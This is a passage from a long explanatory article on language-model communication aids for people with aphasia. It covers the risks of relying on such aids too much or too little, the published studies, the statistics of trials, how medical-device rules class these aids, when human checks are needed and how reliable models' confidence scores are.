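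When the patient uses an aid, an AI scribe should transcribe its clear synthetic voice easily, so a wrong reconstruction of the patient's message would probably enter the notes word for word. Something similar has happened with human interpreters. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* staged visits in English and Spanish with deliberate interpreting errors, and the scribes carried errors into the notes. A doctor who reviews the draft may not catch the mistake, because the note matches what she heard.

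### The harm of too little reliance

People can also rely on an aid too little. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how users who have seen a system make mistakes may ignore its good advice or avoid using it. One embarrassing sentence in front of friends could make someone stop using an aid. Electronic aids had struggled to become part of mainstream clinical practice even before language models. There seem to be no figures yet on how many people abandon language-model aids.

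Such figures would need careful interpretation, since people also give up tools for good reasons. The man who wrote an autobiography stopped using ChatGPT for editing once he had finished the book. Others may recover enough speech to manage without an aid. It is worrying when someone stops using an aid and then talks less.

Having no working aid can cause serious harm. Al-Tamimi and colleagues point out that aphasia of any severity can keep people from rehabilitation, work and relationships, and can lead to isolation and low mood. Patients in hospital often report difficulty expressing their daily and medical needs, according to the plan for the hospital trial. If a patient can't say that a drug makes him sick, the staff may keep giving it to him.

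Staff who turn to a relative instead of an aid are also relying on guesses, though few people would call this over-reliance. Asking a relative can leave the patient out of decisions about his own care. An aid should therefore be compared with what would happen without it, which is often silence or a relative's guess.

In the earlier invented example, the better checker approved 808 right sentences and 30 wrong ones out of 1,000. Suppose that without the aid she could get 300 of those messages across and would never be misunderstood. The aid then adds 508 correct messages and 30 wrong ones. By this rough calculation, she is better off with the aid unless a wrong message does more than about 17 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

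The limit is lower for someone with severe aphasia. In that example's worst case, the speaker approved 665 right sentences and 180 wrong ones. If he could convey only 50 messages without the aid, it would stop being worthwhile once a wrong message did about 3.4 times as much harm as a correct one did good. The harm from a wrong remark about a football match is probably below both limits, and the harm from a wrong dose of medicine above them, so either person could sensibly use the aid freely with friends but have someone check its sentences at the pharmacy.

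## What clinical validation requires and what has been done

That comparison used invented figures because nobody has published real ones. To get real figures, researchers would have to count how many messages people get across with and without an aid, and how many wrong messages reach a listener, but most studies of language-model aids have measured something easier.

### Five questions a study can answer

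1. *Accuracy.* Is the output right when the model works from recordings or transcripts?
2. *Operation.* Can people with aphasia use the aid?
3. *Understanding.* Do listeners receive the message the person meant?
4. *Daily life.* Does the person talk more, do more or feel better?
5. *Safety after release.* Does the aid stay reliable in ordinary use, as people and software change?

A good result on one question doesn't guarantee a good result on the next. A model may reconstruct transcripts well, but someone with a weak right hand may be unable to operate the app it runs in. People may find an app easy to use and still approve wrong sentences. An aid that works in a clinic may go unused afterward.

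Accuracy is the easiest to study, because researchers can use archived transcripts instead of recruiting new participants. Adikari and colleagues did this, as did Salem's team. *Generating Completions for Broca's Aphasic Sentences Using Large Language Models* (2024) is another accuracy study. It describes models trained on artificial examples of Broca's aphasia to complete fragmentary sentences.

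Studies of operation need people with aphasia to try a tool. Mao and colleagues tested their four prototypes this way, and Al-Tamimi and colleagues tested R-SPEAK. Bailey, Herget and colleagues (2024) tested an app called Aphasia-GPT in *Generative AI Applied to AAC for Aphasia*. A11y Paradise's *NarrAid* summarises a study of an app that turns speech and picture cards into an illustrated story. Six people with aphasia and their caregivers compared the app with a picture-based aid that had no AI.

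| Question | What a study has to do | Language-model aids for aphasia so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare output with a reference | Several studies, including those by Salem, Adikari and Al-Tamimi |
| Operation | Watch people with aphasia use the aid | Four small studies, of Mao's prototypes, R-SPEAK, Aphasia-GPT and NarrAid |
| Understanding | Compare what an uninformed listener understood with a meaning fixed beforehand | Apparently none |
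| Daily life | Follow people for months and compare them with others who lack the aid | One man's autobiography, with no comparison |
| Safety after release | Track errors and harm through changes of software | Apparently none |

Ferri-Molla's survey of 80 listeners measured only how plausible the sentences seemed, so it didn't test understanding. Casey Harrell's nearly two years with a brain implant don't provide the missing long-term evidence, because his language is intact.

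Personal accounts provide some of the missing evidence about daily life. *AI helps stroke survivors find their voice* (University of Technology Sydney, 2025) quotes a man with aphasia who told another client that using ChatGPT in his therapy sessions had been "really awesome". He wrote the message with ChatGPT's help, so some of the praise may be in ChatGPT's words. He evidently values the tool, but we can't tell from his message how often it gets his meaning wrong.

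### R-SPEAK, from design to user test

The R-SPEAK paper, published in October 2026, is the fullest account of how a team built such an aid. Three stroke survivors and a carer first helped rank possible features. They considered four essential: showing the corrected phrase for review, reading it aloud, a button to report wrong output, and a way to keep private conversations from influencing later suggestions. They also warned that people with severe speech or reading difficulties might struggle with the app. A group of four can't represent everyone with aphasia, but their list is a sensible starting point. The reporting button would be especially useful to developers, although users can report only the errors they notice.

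The team then compared eight language models on 30 question-and-answer pairs from AphasiaBank. They preferred Mixtral's response in 11 of the 30 cases (36.7%), more often than any other model's. These votes only rank the models, since the team could have chosen a poor sentence because the others were worse, or passed over a good one. Al-Tamimi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can confirm the chosen interpretations, because the speakers were unknown and the exchanges had lost their context.

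In September 2024, four people with aphasia, three moderate and one mild, tried the Mixtral version. One of the four took part with his carer. The participants answered eight prepared questions about booking a holiday. They clicked a mouse to start and stop the recording, and the prototype showed its sentence on the screen.

Afterwards they filled in the System Usability Scale, which uses ten statements such as "I think I would like to use this system frequently" to give a score out of 100. Their scores averaged 75 and ranged from 62.5 to 85. Al-Tamimi and colleagues treat anything above 70 as acceptable. With only four people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60 to 90, so the true average could be above or below 70.

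The scale also measures how easy a system feels to use, not whether it conveys the right message, so a user who never noticed its mistakes could give it the highest score.

The test was a missed opportunity to measure accuracy. Four people answering eight questions would produce 32 sentences, and the only people who knew what those sentences should mean were on the call. The paper doesn't report how many were right, and lists accuracy only as "sometimes good" and "sometimes poor".

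Participants asked for spoken output, editable sentences, a way to record again and a choice between two sentences, which suggests that the version they tried lacked these features. If so, the test left out most of what a user would need to correct the model, as well as the spoken output that the design group had called essential.

All the participants already used a smartphone or computer, and researchers helped them with a web version of the app, which the paper says may have made the feedback too positive. Nobody with severe aphasia took part. The study therefore shows that a few people with mild or moderate aphasia could use a simple prototype with help and liked the idea.

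### Why clinicians were more sceptical

Five speech and language therapists and a physiotherapist watched a demonstration of R-SPEAK and discussed it. They thought it could be one more useful tool, but they were less hopeful than the people with aphasia. One worried about giving people false hope, because conversation has "so many more layers to it than just the language". Another pointed out that users must be able to judge whether the output is right and cope with the effort of doing so. A third doubted that the model could do much with jargon speech.

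They also raised practical problems that the users did not. A monthly fee could widen inequality, and some people with aphasia may not understand a data-sharing agreement well enough to make an informed choice. But they saw uses for the app. One therapist said that ward nurses often struggle to understand patients at weekends, when no therapist is there.

The two groups were partly judging different things. The clinicians were thinking of all their patients, including those with severe aphasia, while the users were thinking of their own lives, in which they often depend on someone else to speak for them. Neither group had much evidence to judge from. One user noted that the prototype covered a single scenario and that "it wasn't very long".

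### Small models and a model as judge

Both groups found the prototype slow, so Al-Tamimi and colleagues looked for a smaller, faster model. They tested 12 models with between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each model interpreted 30 AphasiaBank exchanges ten times, producing 3,600 responses. A larger model, Qwen3:8B, scored every response from 0 to 1 for relevance, completeness and faithfulness (the absence of invented content).

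| Model | Parameters (billions) | Faithfulness | Overall score | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5:3B | 3 | 0.866 | 0.814 | 0.60 |
| Gemma3:1B | 1 | 0.806 | 0.746 | 0.45 |
| Phi4-Mini | 3.8 | 0.796 | 0.772 | 0.82 |
| Llama3.2:1B | 1 | 0.772 | 0.716 | 0.49 |
| Phi3 | 3.8 | 0.761 | 0.757 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5:0.5B | 0.5 | 0.566 | 0.547 | 0.72 |

Qwen2.5:3B had the best overall score of the 12. Mixtral scored only slightly higher, at 0.838, and took 2.42 seconds. A small model can therefore come close to a larger one on this measure and respond much faster, which is encouraging for an aid that has to run on a phone.

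The paper reports marked hallucination in models below 1.5 billion parameters and treats that size as a lower limit, but its figures support a weaker conclusion. The 0.5-billion model did badly, but Gemma3:1B was more faithful than either of the Phi models, which are nearly four times its size. Size clearly matters among the smallest models, but a developer can't assume that every 3-billion model is safer than every 1-billion one.

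The judge's scores also need checking. The researchers compared some of them with human ratings but published no figure for how well the two agreed. They report that the judge's scores were consistent when they repeated the test, but consistent scores can still be wrong. The judge also belongs to the same family of models as the winner, and it may give higher scores to phrasing like its own. This bias has not been demonstrated, and another model from the same family came last.

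An earlier test by the same team shows how much the models' ranking depends on the scoring method. In *Enhancing Aphasia Speech Interpretation using Small Language Models (SLMs)*, Al-Tamimi, Radford and colleagues scored ten small models by cosine similarity, which can give a high score to an output that reverses the intended meaning. The two Phi models did best in that test but came fourth and sixth in the later ranking.

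That test also had a questionable reference. An interviewer asked one speaker, "Do you remember much about your strokes?" The answer began "well the first one. no." and went on to describe hearing the doctors talk. The reference, which a language model had written and the experts had selected, left out the "no" and added that the doctors were discussing the speaker's condition. A faithful output that kept the "no" and added nothing could have lost points because it differed from the reference.

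### The Aphasia-GPT pilot

Aphasia-GPT is a mobile web app that takes spoken input and suggests well-formed sentences based on it. (The R-SPEAK paper describes the app as lacking speech input, but Bailey and colleagues write in their abstract that they designed it to receive speech.) The researchers collected language samples from three people with moderate aphasia, with and without the app, and interviewed them about it.

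This design comes closer than R-SPEAK's to showing whether an aid helps, because each person's speech can be compared with and without the app. But Bailey and colleagues summarised the results in words, and three people are too few to estimate an average benefit.

Their most useful suggestion is that the current app may best suit people with nonfluent aphasia who make few sound errors and have little apraxia. The app needed to work better with less intelligible speech and in a wider range of situations. A later trial could test the suggestion by recruiting both people who fit that description and people who don't.

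### How many trials rule out a serious error

Suppose an aid makes no serious errors in 30 test messages. The chance of that result would be about 21% if its true rate of serious errors were 5%, and about 4% if the rate were 10%. The true rate is therefore unlikely to be above 10%, but it could well be 5%.

Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the error rate, p, for which the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is 5%:

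(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This shortcut is called the rule of three. With no serious errors in 30 trials, the upper limit is about 10%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 trials without a serious error, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. One serious error in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

Even allowing serious errors in 1% of messages is not a demanding standard, because someone who sends 20 messages a day would have a serious error about every five days.

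The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated sentences from one speaker are not. If a woman reads well and checks carefully, she may catch every error in 30 sentences, but that is mainly evidence about her. Someone who confuses "he" and "she" may have the same problem in sentence after sentence. A common correction estimates how many independent trials the data are worth:

effective trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

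Here m is the number of messages from each person, and ρ measures how similar results from the same person are, from 0 (no more similar than results from different people) to 1 (identical). The table uses an invented, moderate value of 0.2 for ρ.

| People | Messages each | Total messages | Effective trials | Upper limit if no serious error occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1% |
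| 60 | 5 | 300 | 167 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 44 | About 7% |

The same problem affects the 3,600 responses in the test of small models. Each model produced 300 responses by running 30 exchanges ten times each. The repetition shows how much a model's answers to the same exchange vary, but gives little evidence about how it would respond to a new speaker.

### What an adequate trial would look like

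A convincing trial would recruit people with mild, moderate and severe aphasia in groups large enough to report separately. Researchers would test each person's reading and sentence comprehension beforehand, since these affect whether the person can catch the aid's mistakes. They would also count it as a failure of the aid when someone can't operate it, because leaving those people out would make the aid look better than it is.

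The researchers would fix the meaning of each message in advance by giving the speaker a picture or a task, as in the message-passing tests of facilitated communication. A speaker might have to ask for soup without cream, move a meeting to Monday, report taking two tablets or refuse an injection. Some messages should be unusual, because models tend to replace these with common ones. The researchers would first ask the speaker to point or gesture to show that they had understood the task. They would not tell the listener the intended message or give the software access to it.

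The listeners should be strangers, because a relative might guess the message without the aid. They should also have to act on what they hear, for instance by fetching an item or writing down a dose. Saving the transcript, the suggested sentences, the approved sentence and the listener's response would let researchers see where each failure began. If the aid offered the right sentence but the speaker chose another, a better speech recogniser wouldn't help.

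Prepared messages make scoring possible, but they aren't what people most want to say, so the trial should also include some free conversation. A therapist should then use pictures and written choices to find out what the speaker meant.

A validation study also needs comparisons. Each person should convey similar messages with their usual aid, with no aid and with a partner trained in supported conversation, in random order. Showing a benefit may take fewer messages than ruling out a rare harm. If an existing aid conveys half of all messages and the new one conveys 65%, a study would need about 170 independent messages with each aid to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, based on a standard calculation.

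The evaluation should then weight errors by severity, because getting a medication dose wrong is much worse than getting a soup order wrong. A panel that includes people with aphasia should choose the weights before anyone sees the results. In this invented example, each method handles 100 messages.

| Outcome | Harm weight | Picture board | Language-model aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker gives up | 2 | 50 | 10 |
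| Wrong detail that soon comes to light | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong dose or reversed refusal | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Total weighted harm | | 105 | 80 |

The language-model aid does less harm overall because so few people give up when using it. If the panel had given the most serious errors a weight of 100, the aid's total would be 130 and the picture board would rank as safer. Researchers should also publish the raw counts so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

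A laboratory test of this kind would answer the question about understanding. To learn about daily life, half the participants could take the aid home at once and the other half several months later. Researchers could compare how often the two groups talk to people outside the family, how they feel, and whether those with the aid still use it. This would be expensive but not unrealistic, since the COMPARE trial of intensive aphasia therapy analysed results from 201 people.

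### When the model changes

A trial tests one version of an aid. The people who rated R-SPEAK used a version running Mixtral, but Qwen2.5:3B did better in the paper's later tests. The usability score of 75 is for the slower Mixtral version, and users could find the faster Qwen version better or worse.

Changes to the speech recogniser, the prompt or the settings can matter just as much. The late-2023 update to Whisper seems to have reduced its hallucinations, but another update could introduce errors that no earlier test had found.

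An update can reduce the model's errors but lead the speaker to approve more wrong sentences, and a developer who tested only the model would record an improvement. Suppose the old version gets 15% of sentences wrong and the speaker catches 80% of these, so 3% of all sentences are wrong and approved. The new version gets only 10% wrong, but its mistakes sound more natural and the speaker catches only 60% of them, so 4% of all sentences are wrong and approved.

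Developers don't need to repeat a full trial after every minor change. They could test every new version on a private bank of recordings with known meanings, including easily reversed messages about doses, pain and consent. A bank of 30 recordings would be far too small, because by the rule of three, a version that made no errors on it could still have an error rate of about 10% (the upper 95% confidence limit). If a new version's sentences differ noticeably in length or style from the old one's, people with aphasia should also try it, because the bank can't show whether users still catch mistakes.

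A company may change or withdraw the version of a model that a trial tested if the model runs on the company's server, whereas a model stored on the user's device can stay unchanged until the developer has tested a replacement. R-SPEAK's participants wanted the aid to learn from its user, but an aid personalised in this way also gradually becomes a version that nobody else has tested.

### How device law classes these aids

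The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts powered communication systems in Class II, the middle of its three risk classes. FDA's *Product Classification* lists them as exempt from premarket notification, in which a maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Makers must still follow the agency's manufacturing-quality rules.

It is uncertain whether a language-model aid for aphasia qualifies for that exemption. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Medicine Devices* (2017) describes these systems as aids for people whose "physical impairment" prevents normal communication, and gives a specialised typewriter as an example. Aphasia comes from physical damage to the brain, but it is a disorder of language.

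The exemption also ends if a device uses "a different fundamental scientific technology" from others of its type. The eCFR's *Physical Medicine Devices*, the online edition of the rules, still listed this limit in July 2026. Unlike a typewriter, a language model can add content that its user did not enter, so the FDA could reasonably require a notification. The FDA seems not to have published a decision on an aid that uses a language model.

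Some Class II devices face much stricter conditions. The same regulations require clinical testing and a training programme for powered exoskeletons, which help people with weak or paralysed legs walk. The FDA could set similar conditions for aids that compose a person's sentences, but it would first have to decide that the risk justifies them.

*Assistive technology*, guidance from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), lists communication aids as examples of medical devices. The agency expects most assistive devices to be Class I, the lowest class, or custom-made. Only devices in Class IIa or above need certification by an outside body, so a Class I aid could go on sale in Great Britain without an independent check that listeners receive the right message.

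The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) deals mainly with AI scribes, and none of its nine examples is a communication aid, but its principles apply to speech products that are medical devices. Makers can't avoid regulation with a disclaimer if they make medical claims in their advertising, and they should reduce known hazards such as hallucination through design before relying on warnings. That order suits aphasia because a warning to check each sentence does little to protect someone who can't read it.

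The guidance also tells makers to reassess a product's legal status every time the product changes. The NHS's *Determining if a technology is a medical device* similarly warns that modifications can change a device's risk class or turn an ordinary product into a medical device.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which also applies in Northern Ireland, counts products that compensate for a disability as medical devices, so software sold as an aid for aphasia would probably qualify. Its class is harder to predict. Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions belongs in Class IIa or higher, while most other software is Class I. An app for ordering lunch would probably be Class I. If its maker promoted it for describing symptoms to doctors, a regulator could argue that it belongs in a higher class, which would require an outside assessment.

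Classing a communication aid as a medical device also gives people a way to report harm. In the UK, patients and clinicians can use the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. The agency looks for patterns across reports, and once found a trend of broken handles on a walking stick. The maker then told customers to destroy the affected sticks and changed its production. A language model's errors may never be reported, because a wrong sentence can be fluent and so harder to notice than a broken handle. People who rely on a device to speak would also find it harder to follow the MHRA's advice to stop using a device that seems unsafe.

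### Whether a general chatbot counts as a device

A general chatbot that someone with aphasia uses as an aid probably falls outside device law in all three places, unless its maker promotes it for that purpose. In the UK, the maker's labelling, instructions and advertising largely determine whether a product has a medical purpose, according to *Borderlines with medical devices and other products in Great Britain*. The MHRA adds that a product anyone can use is unlikely to be a medical device. Under EU law, a product's status also depends on its maker's intended purpose.

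In the US, the FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* includes general-purpose products, such as apps for taking notes or exchanging messages, if their makers don't intend them for medical use. The FDA has a separate list of lower-risk software that may count as a device but which it chooses not to regulate actively. Communication aids aren't among that list's examples, although the list is not exhaustive.

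A therapist who teaches a client to use ChatGPT doesn't change its maker's intended use. The client may benefit a great deal, but device law doesn't require the maker to test the chatbot with people who have aphasia or to warn them when a new version behaves differently. A small company that built an aphasia app on the same model would probably have to meet device rules, even if the app and the chatbot produced identical sentences.

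## Human oversight and when it is needed

If the law doesn't require a chatbot's maker to test it with people who have aphasia, other people have to catch its mistakes. Human oversight of a communication aid means someone other than the speaker checks its output. How much this helps depends on who checks, what they can see, and whether they can stop or correct a message before anyone acts on it.

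| Who checks | What they can see or hear | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar partner | The original speech, gestures and the situation | Object before the listener acts |
| Therapist | Test results and any conversations the user shares | Change the aid's settings, usually after the conversation |
| Maker | Error reports and any logs the user shares | Repair or withdraw a faulty version, usually weeks later |

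Condado and Lobo (2026), in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, describe how a familiar partner helps others understand a speaker. Paulo Condado has cerebral palsy and dysarthria. When he asked questions as a student, a classmate repeated them for the lecturer, Fernando Lobo. Lobo gradually learned to understand him and now often repeats his words for strangers. Condado's language is intact, so he can object if Lobo gets something wrong. When the speaker has aphasia, the partner's correction may also be a guess.

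The maker of a communication aid can't easily tell from logs whether a sentence matches what the person meant. A log may contain "I took one tablet" with no sign that the person meant two.

### Each message, a sample or the user

A partner who checks every message can prevent harm, but has to be there for every conversation. A man who wants to order a meal on his own gains little from an aid if his wife has to approve the order. Partner review makes sense only for the few messages that could do serious harm.

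Reviewing a sample of approved sentences is less intrusive. If 3.6% of the sentences a user approves are wrong, as in the best case of the earlier invented example, a therapist who reviews 20 of them has about a 52% chance of seeing at least one wrong sentence. If one approved sentence in 1,000 contains a serious error, the chance of seeing one in a sample of that size is about 2%. The therapist also has to recognise the error, which probably means going through the sentences with the user while they still remember the conversation. Sampling can reveal a frequent problem, such as an aid that confuses "he" and "she", but it will miss most rare errors.

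A therapist can also assess how well the user catches errors before supplying the aid. She could show the person 40 pictures, each with a sentence, make 20 of the sentences wrong and count how many of those the person rejects. Someone who rejects 19 probably catches between 75% and almost 100% of such errors, while someone who rejects 8 probably catches between 19% and 64%. The result may no longer hold if the person recovers or has another stroke, or if the software changes.

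If someone fails this test, it makes sense to set up the aid differently, for example with pictures and a reminder to involve another person when the subject is medicine. Failing is a poor reason to refuse them an aid, because they may have no other way to hold a conversation.

### A rule for when to ask

Asking "Is this what you meant?" before every sentence would make conversation very slow. A simple rule can help to decide when the question is worth the trouble. Let p be the chance that the sentence is right, L the cost of a wrong message and a the cost of asking. Speaking at once has an average cost of (1 − p) × L. If asking always settles the matter, it costs a. Speaking without asking is therefore better only if:

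(1 − p) × L < a, which gives p > 1 − a / L

The costs below are invented, and only their ratio matters.

| Message | Cost of asking | Cost of a wrong message | Confidence needed to speak without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café order | 1 | 5 | 80% |
| Drug allergy | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Call for an ambulance | 200 | 1,000 | 80% |

The ambulance call needs no more confidence than the café order, because a delay could itself be dangerous.

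People with aphasia may miss a wrong sentence even when asked to check it. If the speaker catches only a share c of the errors, the limit becomes 1 − a / (c × L). With c at 40%, it falls to 50% for the café order and 99.75% for the allergy. Following the rule then means asking less often, because asking catches fewer errors. For a serious message, it is better to find a more reliable check.

Suppose the aid is 99% sure of its sentence, and a trained partner would catch 95% of errors but cost five times as much trouble as asking the speaker. The average total costs are then:

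| Choice | Café order | Drug allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Speak at once | 0.05 | 10 |
| Ask the speaker, who catches 40% of errors | 1.03 | 7 |
| Involve the partner, who catches 95% | 5.00 | 5.5 |

The cheapest choice is to speak at once in the café and to involve the partner for the allergy.

The rule has a serious weakness because the harm from an error depends on what the person meant, and the aid doesn't have that information. For example, a patient may be trying to say that he is allergic to penicillin when the model produces "I'm all right, thanks." Software that rated the risk from this sentence would classify it as small talk. Setting the limit by place as well as by topic would be safer, so that the aid requires confirmation more often in a hospital or pharmacy, whatever the sentence seems to be about.

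### Whether confidence scores are good enough

The rule also needs an accurate value for p. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions. When predicting someone's age at death to within a year, their confidence was 34%, but the true chance of being right was about 10%. They tended to be underconfident on easy questions.

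A gap of this size hardly matters in a café. If a model reports 88% confidence but is right 79% of the time, speaking at once carries an average penalty of 1.05, compared with 1 for asking. A much smaller gap matters far more when the message is about an allergy. A model that reports 99.95% confidence but is right 99% of the time would speak at once, with an average penalty of 10.

Some newer models are better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as the single human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always reporting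 25% confidence. Within each generation, the larger model was better calibrated.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. This matters for aids that run on a phone, because the best model in the R-SPEAK team's later tests has 3 billion parameters. A developer could instead measure how evenly such a model spreads its probability over possible next words, which separates right from wrong answers substantially better than its stated confidence does.

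A model that overestimates its accuracy may still be able to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of solving each of 100 open problems in mathematics. Its estimates were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the problems it went on to solve. A communication aid could use a similar ranking to choose which sentences to query first, but not to decide that a sentence is 99.9% safe.

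Speech recognisers also give confidence scores, usually one per word. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested nine recognisers on typical speech. Even with the best cut-off for each transcript, which nobody could know in advance, the scores missed about half of the errors, and about half of the words they flagged were correct. Highlighting doubtful words did not help 36 people correct transcripts, as they removed 47% of the errors without highlighting and 48% with it. None of them had a reading impairment, so people with aphasia would probably benefit even less.

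A speech recogniser's confidence scores may be least reliable when recognition is hardest. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, added noise to clear recordings and ran them through Whisper. Its confidence scores stayed reasonably accurate in moderate noise. Once the noise was much louder than the speech, 10–20% of its output was wrong but had confidence above 70%. Noise differs from impaired speech, but both give the recogniser less clear information about the words.

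*Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* provides the closest evidence on impaired speech. On one set of dysarthric recordings, a language model that corrected transcripts without using confidence scores raised the word error rate from 10.8% to 20.0%. When the model used the scores, the rate was 10.6%.

The same results show that a fixed cut-off is risky, because almost identical confidence scores went with different amounts of correctable error. Utterances in the low-confidence half of that set had an average score of 0.954. The high-confidence utterances in another set averaged 0.956, yet the model found a useful correction for 17.5% of them, compared with 9.6% in the first set. A developer would have to check the scores against each user's own speech.

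No published study seems to have tested whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy when it reconstructs aphasic speech. Current scores might be good enough for ordering at a café, but telling someone about an allergy requires stronger evidence. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 independent trials without a serious error to show with 95% confidence that such errors occur less than once in 1,000 uses, and nobody has published a test of that size.

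### Signs of severity inside a model

A developer might look for a warning sign inside the model. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) examines the numbers that 11 models compute internally as they process AphasiaBank transcripts. The researchers averaged these numbers for speakers with aphasia and for controls, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is an "aphasia direction", and a transcript's position along it works as a rough severity score.

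This score correlated fairly well with the speakers' Aphasia Quotients, from −0.76 to −0.81 across models when people retold Cinderella and from −0.64 to −0.70 when they explained how to make a sandwich. The correlations are negative because a lower quotient means more severe aphasia. They are also slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer of each model gave the strongest result.

In principle, an aid could hand over to a human partner when the internal score passed a limit, but the researchers did not test whether the score predicts wrong reconstructions. It may not predict them well, because in Adikari's study even the Aphasia Quotient was only weakly related to how well the model did. The internal score also came from human transcripts of whole stories and instructions, so it may be a poor guide to a two-word request. The researchers left out global aphasia, the most severe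 type.

A severity score would also tend to flag the same people repeatedly. It would trigger a handover at nearly every sentence for someone with severe aphasia, but could miss someone with mild aphasia saying "one tablet" instead of "two". A sudden change in one person's score might be more informative, because it could reflect exhaustion or even a new stroke, but nobody seems to have tested this either.

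Severity is probably a better guide to when oversight is needed in dysarthria, where the main problem is speech recognition. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* cites earlier studies in which word error rates often exceeded 30% for moderate dysarthria and 60% for severe dysarthria. At a 60% error rate, an aid should probably ask the person to type or point instead, if they can.

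### Situations that need another check

Some messages are important enough that nobody should rely on the aid's sentence alone, however confident the software is.

| Situation | Possible error | Another way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to treatment | A refusal becomes an agreement | Show each option as a picture, then ask again the other way round |
| Medication and pain | Wrong dose, or pain in the wrong place | Look at the packet and the medical record; ask the person to point to the body or a pain scale |
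| Assessment of mental capacity | The model supplies reasoning the person did not express | Use pictures and written choices, and keep the person's own words |
| Police and court evidence | The sentence swaps who did what to whom | Use a trained intermediary and keep the original recording |
| Money | Wrong amount or recipient | Show the figure and the recipient's photograph; delay large payments |

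Asking the opposite question as well helps detect automatic agreement. If a patient says yes to both "Do you want the operation?" and "Do you want to go home without it?", the doctor knows neither answer is reliable yet. She can then draw the two outcomes and ask him to point to the one he wants.

Mental capacity is the ability to make a particular decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, assessors in England and Wales consider whether a person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it up and communicate a choice by any means. They must presume that the person has capacity, and must take all practicable steps to help them before concluding otherwise. Providing a communication aid may be one of those steps, and refusing to let someone use one could make them appear to lack capacity when they have it.

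A language model can also distort an assessment by making a person seem to understand more than she has shown. Suppose a woman with aphasia says "home" and "stairs", and her aid produces "I want to go home, and I understand that I might fall on the stairs." The assessor needs to hear the second half from her, and the model may have made it up. During an assessment, the aid should stay close to a plain transcript. The assessor could then use pictures of the stairs and of a fall to find out what she understands.

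In supported decision-making, people choose someone they trust to help them understand their options and communicate a decision, but they make the decision themselves. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to give disabled people access to the support they need to exercise their legal capacity. A communication aid can be part of that support, but it shouldn't replace the supporter, who can notice a worried face and go back over a point.

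In England and Wales, a vulnerable witness may give evidence through an intermediary, a communication specialist who is often a speech and language therapist. The intermediary assesses the witness beforehand, advises lawyers and police on how to phrase their questions, and steps in when communication breaks down. Intermediaries can explain questions and answers, but their duty is to the court, and they declare that they will carry out the role faithfully.

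A model cannot make such a commitment, and it may turn "he... push... me" into "I pushed him." False accusations made through facilitated communication show how much damage a mistaken statement can do. If a witness uses an aid, the court should have the recording, the raw transcript and every sentence the aid offered, so both sides can see what the model added.

### What professional bodies say

Professional guidance mostly concerns therapists' own use of AI. The UK's Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists (RCSLT) published its principles in May 2026. RCSLT's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) does mention communication aids, noting that AI features inside them may not be visible as AI but need the same critical oversight as other tools. It also warns that AI may be less accurate with atypical speech and that its output can sound authoritative when wrong.

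Under the principles, therapists should verify all AI output before use. This is sensible for a therapy handout, but no therapist could check every sentence a client speaks through an aid. Other parts are easier to apply. Therapists should explain the risks and limitations of AI tools that clients use without a therapist's oversight. Clients must not have to accept an AI tool as a substitute for a therapist, and services that introduce AI need a clear way to report incidents. The principles don't specify which of a client's messages someone else should check.

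In the US, ASHA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Clinicians in Audiology and Speech-Language Pathology* says that members have an ethical duty to evaluate any technology they use in their work, and that AI cannot replace the clinician. The examples in ASHA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Considerations* include a report template and a handout about reading disorders, which a clinician can take time to correct. Speech Pathology Australia has also issued ethical guidance on AI, according to ASHA's *additional ai resources and guidance*.

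A therapist who recommends a language-model aid can reasonably infer from this guidance that she should test it with the client first and then follow up, but she has little help deciding how many errors are too many.

### Privacy and the right to take risks

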